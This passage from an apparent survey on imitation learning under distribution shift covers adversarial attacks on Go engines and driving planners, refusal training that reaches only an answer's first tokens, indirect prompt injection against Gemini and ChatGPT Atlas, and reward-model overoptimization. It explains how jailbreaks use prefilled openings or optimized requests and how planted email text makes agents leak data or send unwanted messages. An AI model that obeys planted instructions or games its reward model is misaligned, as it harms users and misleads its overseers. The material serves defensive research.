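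Tseng and colleagues lean towards the other interpretation, that the network only memorizes particular shapes and never learns what a ring is, however many examples it gets. The attacks look only slightly different to a person, and the same simple defence works against all of them, but the victims apparently had to learn each variant separately. The transformer also failed, so the fault is not limited to convolutional networks, but the mixed network did better with rings, which suggests that design still matters.

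The theory of imitation with features connects the two interpretations. If a network has a feature that detects whether a group loops back on itself, examples of a few rings may be enough for it to learn to handle all of them. Without such a feature, every new kind of ring is in effect a new state, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of kinds. More data might cause the feature to form, once memorizing separate shapes becomes harder than learning the general rule.

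Nine adversaries with similar habits provide too little variety to show whether the main problem is coverage or the network and training method. To help find out, developers could generate many kinds of ring at random, train networks on different numbers of kinds, and test them on kinds left out of training. If errors on the unseen rings kept falling as the variety grew, the main problem would be coverage. If errors levelled off, the network or the training method would need to change.

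Solving the ring problem would still leave KataGo vulnerable to the gift attack, which depends on a rare combination of moves and a rule that almost never matters. KataGo may have other weaknesses of this kind that adversaries have not yet found because rings are easier to exploit.

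## Hostile road traffic and exploited trading programs

Driving is a more direct test of the theory of behaviour cloning than Go or the robot games, where most victims learned by self-play. Many planners, the programs that choose a car's path and speed, learn by imitating human drivers and then share the road with people who may treat them differently from human drivers. However, the experiments with the clearest crash rates under attack used planners that learned in other ways, and most evidence on cloned planners comes from tests in which nobody was trying to make them crash.

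### Good predictions and bad driving

An open-loop test shows a planner moments from a recorded drive and compares its plans with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plans, so an error changes what the planner sees next. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) reports that the planners that imitate best in open-loop tests are often not the best drivers in closed-loop tests.

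In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) ran into this problem at Waymo. They trained a planner on about 30 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. It received a simplified overhead map with other vehicles drawn as boxes, so it did not have to interpret camera images. The planner still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

As a remedy, they added invented mistakes to the training data. They took a recorded drive, shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to the original route. They used that path as the correct answer, so they didn't need to ask a driver for one. They also penalized plans in which the car hit something or left the road. In 20 tests that started the car off-centre before a curve, the plain clone never recovered. A clone trained with the invented mistakes but without the penalties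 recovered in half of the tests, and the final model recovered in all of them. On undisturbed recordings, the plain clone predicted the human's path more accurately than the final model.

Also at Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues combined cloning with reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Their planner lost reward when it came within about a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. On the hardest 1% of scenes, the share of runs with a collision or a departure from the road fell from 5.79% for cloning to 2.59%. Over all scenes it fell only from 3.64% to 2.81%, so the reward helped most where human examples were scarce. Some of the gain may have come from overcautious driving, because the new planner covered 88% of the human driver's distance, while the clone covered 98%.

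Recent planners have the same problem. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On recorded moments, the four models with open-loop scores produced acceptable plans for 86% to 95% of turns. In closed loop, where the models' plans were carried out, the six models completed an average of 36% of turns, even though the rule was more lenient. At-fault collisions with other vehicles made up only about a tenth of the failures.

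Small errors inside the junction often ruined a turn. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entry, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, usually less than two degrees, made about half of the failed turns succeed. An opponent who could make a car enter a junction at a slightly wrong angle might cause such failures on purpose, though nobody tried this.

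### Learning from one's own errors or from pushes

Gao and colleagues then retrained a lane-keeping model that was not designed for such turns. Training on recorded drives raised its success rate on one set of turns from 19% to 51%, and a round of DAgger raised it to 76%. The expert was a simple rule that drew a path back to the human driver's line from wherever the model had strayed. Leaving the states the model had reached by itself out of the training data lowered the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on three sets of turns.

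They also pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained it to return, much as in ChauffeurNet. The model handled 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained for equally long without them. But it did no better on ordinary turns, and on one set it did 17 points worse. It had learned to rely more on the navigation system's route, which was sometimes metres off. Training on pushes may therefore help against an opponent who pushes the car in the same way, without fixing the errors the car makes on its own.

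*OPTED* (2026) also found that planners benefit from making their own mistakes. Practice drives with corrections from a teacher raised one planner's simulator score from 26.5 to 41.8 and another's from 3.9 to 37.1. An alternative method that kept the practice drives close to the recorded ones raised scores less.

An expert's advice can come too late to prevent a crash. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found that some of their expert's plans for the moments before a collision would not have prevented it. They gave the expert more paths and speeds to choose from, and tested each in a short simulation. In some practice drives, the expert took over when ordinary braking would no longer prevent a crash but another manoeuvre still would. The planner's score on long routes rose from 22 to 45, and its success rate in unfamiliar scenes from 55% to 63%. However, the simulations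 assume that surrounding vehicles hold their current steering and acceleration, so they would be wrong about a driver who follows the car as it swerves.

More information can also hurt a cloned planner. According to *DriveMLP* (2026), Diffusion Planner, a leading planner, lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop tests when it received extra data about its own motion. It probably learned to repeat its previous action, as the clone did in the yellow-light example.

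### How simulators produce hostile traffic

Hostile drivers rarely appear in recordings, so researchers create them by altering recorded traffic. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, call their method STRIVE. It works as follows:

1. Train a model of traffic on real recordings. The model describes each vehicle's next six seconds by a short list of numbers and estimates how probable each list is.
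2. Take a real scene and adjust the numbers for the other vehicles so that one of them comes closer to the planner's car.
3. Penalize improbable movements, but relax this penalty for the vehicle closest to causing a crash, because the recordings contain no crashes.
4. Run the planner in the altered scene to see how it reacts, and repeat.

A rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. The traffic model made the attacks more plausible. In tests against a car that replayed a recorded drive, STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard as those of a method without such a model.

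STRIVE takes minutes per scene, too long for a learner that needs thousands of fresh attacks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, whose title stands for closed-loop adversarial training, cut this to about three seconds. A program that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths for one opposing vehicle. CAT compares each path with the learner's five latest drives through the scene and gives it the score

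P(path) × Σⱼ P(driveⱼ) × P(crash | path, driveⱼ).

The first factor favours realistic paths, because a path that is twice as likely in ordinary traffic needs only half the chance of a crash to get the same score. The simulator replays the highest-scoring path while the learner trains, and the process repeats as the learner improves.

An opponent in CAT follows a fixed path regardless of what the learner does, whereas a person can adjust an attack as the car reacts. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) comes closer to a human attacker by steering the hostile car while the planner is driving. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) keeps the fixed path but extends such attacks to planners that drive from camera images, generating images that match the altered traffic.

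*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a tension in all this work. Aiming only for crashes can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism can make the attacks ineffective. These methods also judge realism by ordinary traffic, which is a problem for simulating deliberate attacks. A model of ordinary traffic would assign a very low probability to driving head-on at a Waymo car, as the Arizona man reportedly did.

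### Crash rates before and after training

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) refined CAT by steering it away from attacks that no driver could survive and by choosing scenes the learner was likely to fail. The table compares the three methods. The "before" figures are for planners tuned or trained without hostile scenes.

| Study | Type of planner | Crashes in hostile scenes | Crashes in ordinary scenes |
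|---|---|---|---|
| Rempe and colleagues | Rule-based | 68.6% before, 51.4% after | 4.6% before, 6.0% after |
| Zhang and colleagues (CAT) | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% before, 28.2% after | 19.9% before, 13.4% after |
| Mei and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 40.3% before, 31.4% after | 18.7% before, 11.8% after |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because they use different scenes and planners. Within each row, hostile scenes remained far more dangerous than ordinary ones even after training.

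Rempe and colleagues searched for better settings for their rule-based planner instead of retraining a network. The new settings helped in hostile scenes but made ordinary driving worse. Adding a second group of settings, used only when a learned detector flagged danger, brought the crash rate back to 4.6% in ordinary driving and left it at 54.3% in hostile scenes.

Training against crude attacks can make a planner too cautious. A planner that Zhang and colleagues trained against hand-written attacks crashed in 30.3% of hostile scenes, almost as low a rate as with CAT. But in ordinary traffic it completed only 62% of its route, compared with 72% for the planner trained with CAT.

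CAT generated new attacks against each trained planner before testing it, which is a harder test than replaying old ones. The attacks still came from the same generator, which chose from 32 paths. In Go and in the robot games, newly trained attackers beat defences that had worked against earlier attacks, so these crash rates may understate how often a different attacker could cause a crash.

*RiskStage* (2026) offers more direct evidence on planners that learn by imitation, as end-to-end driving models usually do. It fine-tuned three of these models, which turn camera images into a planned path, on different mixtures of ordinary and hostile scenes. Training only on hostile scenes gave the fewest collisions in open-loop tests on such scenes, but mixtures with 25% or 50% hostile scenes gave the best closed-loop driving. Similarly, the humanoid runner that trained only against its adversary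 could no longer play well against a normal blocker.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

If several cars box in a planner and one rams it, the crash is not evidence that the planner learned badly. The expert would crash from that state too, so no action there counts as a mistake under the definition of recoverability. Training on such scenes also does not teach the planner to favor one action over another.

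After each successful attack, Rempe and colleagues ran a second search for a path that would have kept the planner's car safe, with the other vehicles held to their hostile paths. They found one for 82% of crashes with the replayed human drive and 87% with the rule-based planner, and discarded the other crashes. Being hit from behind was the type of crash that most often had no solution.

Mei and colleagues call a scene solvable if at least one possible policy can get through it safely. Nobody can try every policy, so they use one rule-based expert that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go, and count a scene as solvable if this expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route. The expert failed in 606 of about 15,000 generated attacks. Retraining the generator to favor attacks the expert could survive cut the failures to 20. The attacks remained about as dangerous,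 with an average minimum time to collision of about 0.58 seconds. Before Mei and colleagues added their method of choosing scenes, planners trained on solvable attacks crashed in 33.3% of hostile scenes, compared with 35.8% for CAT.

Both tests can misclassify crashes. An expert who knows the future can brake before another car starts to swerve, so a "solvable" scene may still defeat any driver without that knowledge. But the expert used by Mei and colleagues can only brake or accelerate, so it may fail where steering away would have worked. A fairer comparison would be a skilled driver who sees only what the planner sees. Bansal and colleagues lacked such a driver in 2018, when their final model hit the parked car in 10% of tests. In some of those tests the model's car started too fast to get around the parked one, so they did not treat the 10% as a measure of the model's absolute ability.

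Another approach is to compare planners on the same events. Gao and colleagues cite a benchmark called NavSafe-∞, in which the best of 20 learned policies handled 62% of dangerous events and a rule-based planner handled 81%. In at least 19% of the events, therefore, the best learned policy failed where the rule-based planner succeeded.

Some crashes also result from how the simulator works. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the other cars replayed recorded movements and could not brake. Of 40 sampled failures of their combined planner, 15 occurred when the planner departed from the recorded drive and a replayed car ran into it. On HUGSIM, one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, a replay of the human drive scored 0.88 without inserted traffic but 0.15 with it, because the replayed car could not react to the inserted traffic.

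### Driving without demonstrations

In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues proposed a rival remedy, Gigaflow, which uses no recorded human driving. According to *SHRED* (2026), one policy controls cars, pedestrians and cyclists and learns from self-play on a massive scale. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because more human recordings are expensive, while a simulator can cover more states with more computing power. The paper also proposes a form of DAgger within self-play as a more efficient way to train policies that drive from images.

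According to *TerraZero* (2026), Gigaflow's policies cope well with changes in the distribution of states, but they trained only on artificial maps where all agents followed the same rules of motion. Self-play also leaves out opponents who want a crash, unless the designers add them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) illustrates the risk. It trained policies along similar lines for use in the Estonian city of Tartu, and they fell short of Gigaflow's results, partly because they relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that self-play drivers can also diverge from human habits, making it hard to coordinate safely with people.

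Some versions of self-play address the missing opponents. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) mentions one in which a teacher proposes difficult but solvable scenes, which improved driving in rare situations. The teacher's role is similar to that of the exploiters in league training. It is unclear whether it would find the weaknesses a determined human attacker finds, since KataGo also trained on a vast amount of self-play and was still exploitable.

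### People who exploit predictable reactions

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The protesters only needed to know that a cone would have this effect and did not need access to the software.

The cone was certainly unusual, but that does not show that a learned policy failed. Engineers may have written a rule by hand to stop the car when something large sits on the bonnet, which is a reasonable precaution. An onlooker cannot tell whether the car is following such a rule or a network has misjudged an unfamiliar image.

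Two Norwegian day traders exploited a pricing program in a similar way. They worked out how a broker's program changed its prices after each trade in shares that few people were trading. They used small trades to move the price in the direction they wanted, then made a larger trade at the new price. A court in Oslo convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but the Supreme Court of Norway acquitted them in 2012. The traders profited because the program was predictable, but it appears to have followed fixed rules, in which case it had no training distribution to leave.

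More recent examples also involve predictable caution. The Austin driver who pulls out in front of Waymo cars relies on them to stop, as do the people in the 2026 videos who jump in front of automated cars. These cases show that people look for such reactions and exploit them, sometimes for money and sometimes for amusement. Investigators can't tell from these cases what inside the system caused the reaction. They would need the company's records of what the car detected, which component ordered the stop and whether similar situations occurred in training.

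Such cases also do not show how often attacks happen or succeed, because people tend to film the attempts that work, and courts see only the traders someone reports. The measurements of cut-ins around Waymo cars come closer to giving a rate because they include ordinary encounters, but they do not show the drivers' motives.

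## Language models trained on demonstrations

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to example answers, written by people or by a stronger model, by minimizing

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is token number t of the example answer. This is behaviour cloning with log loss. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the example. Each action changes the state in the simplest possible way, by adding a token to the end.

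Agents that use tools take larger steps. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) treat the whole interaction so far as the state and a complete turn as the action. A turn may contain reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file, and the command's result becomes part of the next state.

Those results often contain text written by others. When an agent opens a web page or reads a message from another agent, the author of that text has made a move, as a driver does by changing lanes. A user makes a move with every message. In the formula for the probability of a run of play, fine-tuning fits π to the expert, and ν is the policy of whoever writes the text the agent reads.

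An opponent in Connect4 has at most seven moves to choose from, whereas a message of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. A deployed language model therefore hardly ever receives a state that occurs word for word in its training data, and has to rely on similarities between texts. For such a model, a state is off-distribution if that kind of text was absent or rare in training. Engineers can try attacks on a simulated inbox without endangering anyone, which is an advantage over those who work on driving, but they can test only a tiny share of the messages an opponent could write.

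### Corrections for an agent's own mistakes

Coding agents trained to imitate an expert drift away from it, as robots do. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two clones of it many times on ten software bugs. At each turn, they converted the text so far into a list of numbers, then compared the distribution of these lists for each clone with the expert's. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

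Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to let the student start a task and have the expert take over at a random turn, usually within the first 30, and finish it. They keep only runs whose final code passes the tests, and train the student only on the expert's turns. The expert finishes the task instead of supplying single actions as in DAgger, so the final code can be tested. But they acknowledge that DAgger's guarantee no longer applies, because many of the states now come from the expert.

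Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. The teacher supplies an answer in every state and also acts at randomly chosen turns, less often as training goes on. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests a method that uses the teacher less, often having it take over for only a few turns. The table compares all three methods with cloning from full demonstrations.

| Study | Task | Student's size (parameters) | Cloning | With corrections |
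|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauffer and colleagues | Fixing real software bugs | 32 billion | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Fixing real software bugs | 4 billion | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Fixing real software bugs | 8 billion | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | Command-line tasks | 8 billion | Baseline | 5.4 points higher |
| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | Answering questions by searching | 3 billion | Baseline | 0.5 points higher |
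| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | Household text game | 0.5 billion | Baseline | 1.1 points higher |

The first row compares 3,000 full demonstrations with 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs, so the gain doesn't come from more data. Li and colleagues' method also beat on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own runs using the teacher's token probabilities, by 3.9 and 3.6 points. The gain in the household game could be due to chance. On the command-line tasks, the corrections gave the better result, and the teacher's work cost 83% less. With only 70 test tasks, though, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10.4 points.

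A single correct action may not be enough to show an agent how to recover. On the command-line tasks, three turns from the teacher raised the score by 7.8 points more than one turn did. But very long continuations can do harm, and dropping the last turns of the longest ones seemed to help slightly in the search and household tasks, perhaps because a teacher that needs many turns is itself struggling.

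Li and colleagues measured the difference between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities in states that the student reached by itself. Cloning first reduced this difference from about 0.27 to 0.10, but it rose to 0.126 with more demonstrations. With corrections, it stayed near 0.10. The extra demonstrations made the student a worse imitator in the states where it would have to act, as the theory of covariate shift predicts.

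*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is more selective about which states to correct. Its student writes programs that test hardware designs. The student produces several drafts, and the teacher revises the one that exercises the least of the design. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way eventually passed 69.2% of tasks, 5.3 percentage points more than its teacher. Picking the worst draft resembles MURMAIL's search for disagreement, except that every candidate is one of the student's own attempts.

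None of the three studies in the table included planted misleading text, so the students practised recovering from their own mistakes, such as searching the wrong file, but never encountered a file written to deceive them. An attacker who plants such a file creates the equivalent of state 3 in the three-state game.

### Refusals that cover only the first words

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, partly with example refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that this training mostly affects how an answer begins. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing a version without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore pass ordinary safety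 tests even if training changes only the first few tokens of its answers.

An extreme case shows the danger. Let h be a harmful answer to request x, with first token h₁. Its probability is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

If the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, the model never gives this answer on its own but always completes it when someone else supplies h₁. Training on example refusals sets the first factor but barely changes the second, because the people who write them don't begin a harmful answer and then break off. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers has the same gap. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely reaches the states after h₁, so it is rarely penalized for what it would do there.

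A model can get past the refusal by accident or because of an attacker. If the sampling settings make unlikely tokens more common, the model may skip its usual opening by chance and continue from there, which is ordinary compounding error. An attacker can search for a wording of the request that makes a compliant opening likely or, where the interface allows it, supply the opening directly. When the opening is supplied, the model reaches the unfamiliar state without first making a mistake.

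Qi and colleagues added the missing recovery examples. They took 256 harmful requests, gave the model up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and trained it to refuse from that point. In half the cases they supplied no harmful tokens, so the model also learned from ordinary refusals. They included harmless requests paired with the model's original answers to keep it useful. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

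| How the model gets past the refusal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attacker optimizes the request, first benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Attacker optimizes the request, second benchmark | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, first benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, second benchmark | 84.3% | 1.0% |

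On a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. A small number of examples reduced both accidental and deliberate failures, which is good evidence that missing data caused much of the problem.

Even after recovery training, optimized requests still succeeded nearly one time in five, and Qi and colleagues warn that future attacks may adapt to the new training. The model also remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful examples, which changes the policy itself instead of the states it encounters. Their test did not include supplied openings longer than those in the recovery examples.

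Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer openings. After 500 harmful tokens, the model Gemma 2 refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four benchmarks with recovery training, and at most 1.3% of the time without it, so the training partly carried over to long openings. They think recovery training only moves the point of failure further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that training in stages on pairs of better and worse answers can also affect later parts of an answer. At token positions 20 to 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses harmful text rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

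### Retraining against planted instructions

The main threat to agents that read email and web pages is prompt injection, which means planting text so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Google DeepMind describes a programme against it in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In each test, a simulated conversation contains something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks the Gemini model to summarize an email or calendar entry that contains a planted instruction to send the private item to the attacker. The attack counts as successful only if Gemini issues the command that would send it.

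Automated attackers refined the planted text over many queries to the model. The researchers used the results to retrain Gemini as follows:

1. Generate thousands of planted texts that succeed against the current model.
2. Run the model again on the same conversations with a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information.
3. Keep the answers in which the model does what the user asked and ignores the planted instruction.
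4. Fine-tune the model to give those answers, and add reinforcement learning.

This is close to MAIL-BRO, except that the expert is the same model with a reminder.

The researchers then reran their attackers from scratch against the retrained model, Gemini 2.5. They had left the calendar out of the training data to see whether the defence carried over to a new tool. The table gives the success rate of each attacker's best planted text, tested on conversations the attacker hadn't used in its search.

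| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search over plain-language texts | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Plain-language texts revised by a critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens added to a request | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The results were much better against attacks that the researchers had prepared for Gemini 2.0. The success rate of these attacks fell from 92% to 18% across five tools that were also missing from the training data. As with KataGo, retraining worked well against old attacks but far less well against an attacker who could search for new ones. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of retraining. The paper suggests that general improvements in the model's abilities may have limited the gains against plain-language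 attacks.

OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in its web browser, Atlas. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and lets it try each attack on a simulated copy of the agent, whose private reasoning the attacker can read. OpenAI then retrains the agent, prioritizing attacks that still work. In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much the loop helps. OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like fraud against people, will probably never be fully solved.

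New attacks have also exposed weaknesses in other defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new planted texts for five models on six sets of tasks, and found that testing against a fixed list of attacks often makes a defence look much more effective than it is. *CoER* (2026) trains the attacker and the defender together, so the defender doesn't face a fixed list.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.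 In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The risk evidently depends heavily on which states the attacker can reach.

### Missing coverage or conflicting instructions

A planted instruction can look ordinary. For example, a model's training may contain many examples in which forwarding a document on request was correct. Google DeepMind identifies the root cause as the model confusing trusted instructions with untrusted data. *AutoPI* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that the model should follow instructions from the developer or user and treat retrieved text only as information. On this explanation, the model fails in a familiar state because it follows the wrong person's request.

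The yellow-light example suggests how fine-tuning could produce this confusion. The clone learned to repeat its previous action because that usually matched what the drivers did. Similarly, if nearly every request in the demonstrations comes from the user, a model that follows any request fits them as well as one that follows only the user's. To distinguish the two rules, the training data would need examples in which a web page asks for one thing and the user for another, not just more demonstrations of the same kind. A conflict between instructions may therefore be the kind of state that the data lack.

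The results for Gemini partly fit both explanations. Retraining almost eliminated the random-token attacks, which produce the strangest text, as expected if the problem was unfamiliarity. Plain-language attacks, which look more like legitimate requests, were harder to remove, but they are also more varied, so the training examples may have covered less of their range. The 0% on the calendar is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Google DeepMind had seen attacks optimized against a defended model do worse than ones carried over from an undefended model, perhaps because the defence made the search harder without removing the weakness.

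The calendar results for plain-language attacks support the coverage explanation. Before retraining, the branching search succeeded almost every time through both tools. Afterwards, it succeeded 53.6% of the time through email, which was in the training data, and 94.6% of the time through the calendar, which was not. If the model had learned a general rule about whose instructions to follow, the choice of tool should have mattered less. However, this compares only two tools, and they may differ in other ways.

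The warning's effect favours the conflict explanation. When a warning followed the retrieved text, the branching search succeeded against Gemini 2.0 through the calendar only 10.8% of the time, without any retraining. Retraining the model as well lowered the rate to 6.2%. The model could already ignore the planted instruction, much as the humanoid runner could get past its adversary when the runner was blinded. The warning is broad, however, because it tells the model not to reveal private information even when the user wants to share it.

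Refusals show a similar gap between a model's abilities and its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Most well-trained models then refused more than 95% of the time, even deep into an answer. A simple classifier using the model's activations at that marker could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. The information needed to refuse was present, but the model's choice of the next token didn't reflect it. Missing training coverage could still be the cause, because the marker may work by putting the model back at the start of a turn, where it was trained to refuse.

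*ToolHazard* (2026) separates the effect of training on particular attacks from the effect of training in general. It tested one 8-billion-parameter model on three styles of attack. The attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time before training, 28.8% after training on tasks without attacks, 26.9% after training on three other styles of attack, and 25.5% after training on all six styles. Unfamiliarity with a style of attack therefore explains little of the failure in this experiment. Even after training on all six styles, the model followed about a quarter of the planted instructions, which suggests that it had not learned a reliable rule about whom to obey.

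Missing coverage is the better explanation for refusals that fail after a supplied opening, since 256 suitable examples removed most of those failures. It explains only part of the evidence on planted instructions, and conflict between instructions probably explains much of the rest. A direct test would place the same instruction in both user messages and retrieved pages, and separately vary how common its wording is in the training data. Engineers would need broader training examples if success depended mainly on rare wording, or a better way for the model to track who wrote each part of its input if common wording worked just as well from a web page.

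Even perfect tracking would leave some cases undecided. If a user asks an agent to read the day's email and do whatever needs doing, following a request in an email is sometimes right. Whether to pay an emailed invoice depends on what the user intended, which may not be clear from the text. An expert who labels such a state has to guess too, so querying the expert doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI advises users to avoid such broad instructions and to check what the agent proposes before it sends an email or completes a purchase.

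## Reward models, verifiers and monitors under pressure from the agents they judge

People can check only a small share of what language models produce, so developers train other models to do much of the judging. Reward models score answers while a language model is in training, and verifiers estimate whether a solution is correct. Safety classifiers and other monitors check a system in use and stop it when something looks harmful. These overseers have training distributions of their own, and the agent being judged chooses the inputs they receive.

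An agent can push a reward model off its training distribution without intending to mislead anyone. If the reward model overrates long answers, training on its scores makes the agent's answers longer, until they are longer than any the reward model learned from. A driving model trained by imitation reaches unfamiliar states by accident, but training on an overseer's scores pulls the agent towards the overseer's mistakes, because mistakes in the agent's favour earn reward.

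### Optimizing against a reward model

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and ask people which answer is better. The reward model gives each answer y a score R(y), and training adjusts the scores until the formula

P(people prefer y₀ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y₁) − R(y₀)))

fits the recorded choices. A lead of one point then means a predicted preference of 73%. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

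If this optimization goes on long enough, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which is known as overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

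They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the language model had moved, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers of the optimized model π, where π₀ is the initial model. With d for the square root of this divergence, the average gold score followed

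R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it fades. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers.

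The table follows one question from these experiments, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to pick from | Subject of the answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is 1.18 for ten answers and 1.90 for a hundred. Between those two points the proxy score rose by 0.66 and the gold score fell by 0.82. Scores for a single question are much noisier than the averages behind the curves, and in this case the gold score later recovered. The gold model eventually rated the pothole above the traditional answer, the sponge. An agent optimized directly against the gold model would presumably find that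 model's mistakes too.

The coverage coefficient helps explain why best-of-n sampling puts fairly little pressure on the proxy. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as common as it was under the initial model, whose answers the proxy learned from. With ten answers to pick from, the proxy's average error can therefore grow at most tenfold. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it can turn an answer that the initial model almost never gave into the usual one.

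Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to noise, which reduces the gain but cannot by itself make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution, which is covariate shift for the overseer. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Larger language models did not overoptimize more, but the experiments compared only two sizes.

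Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

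√min{log M, K},

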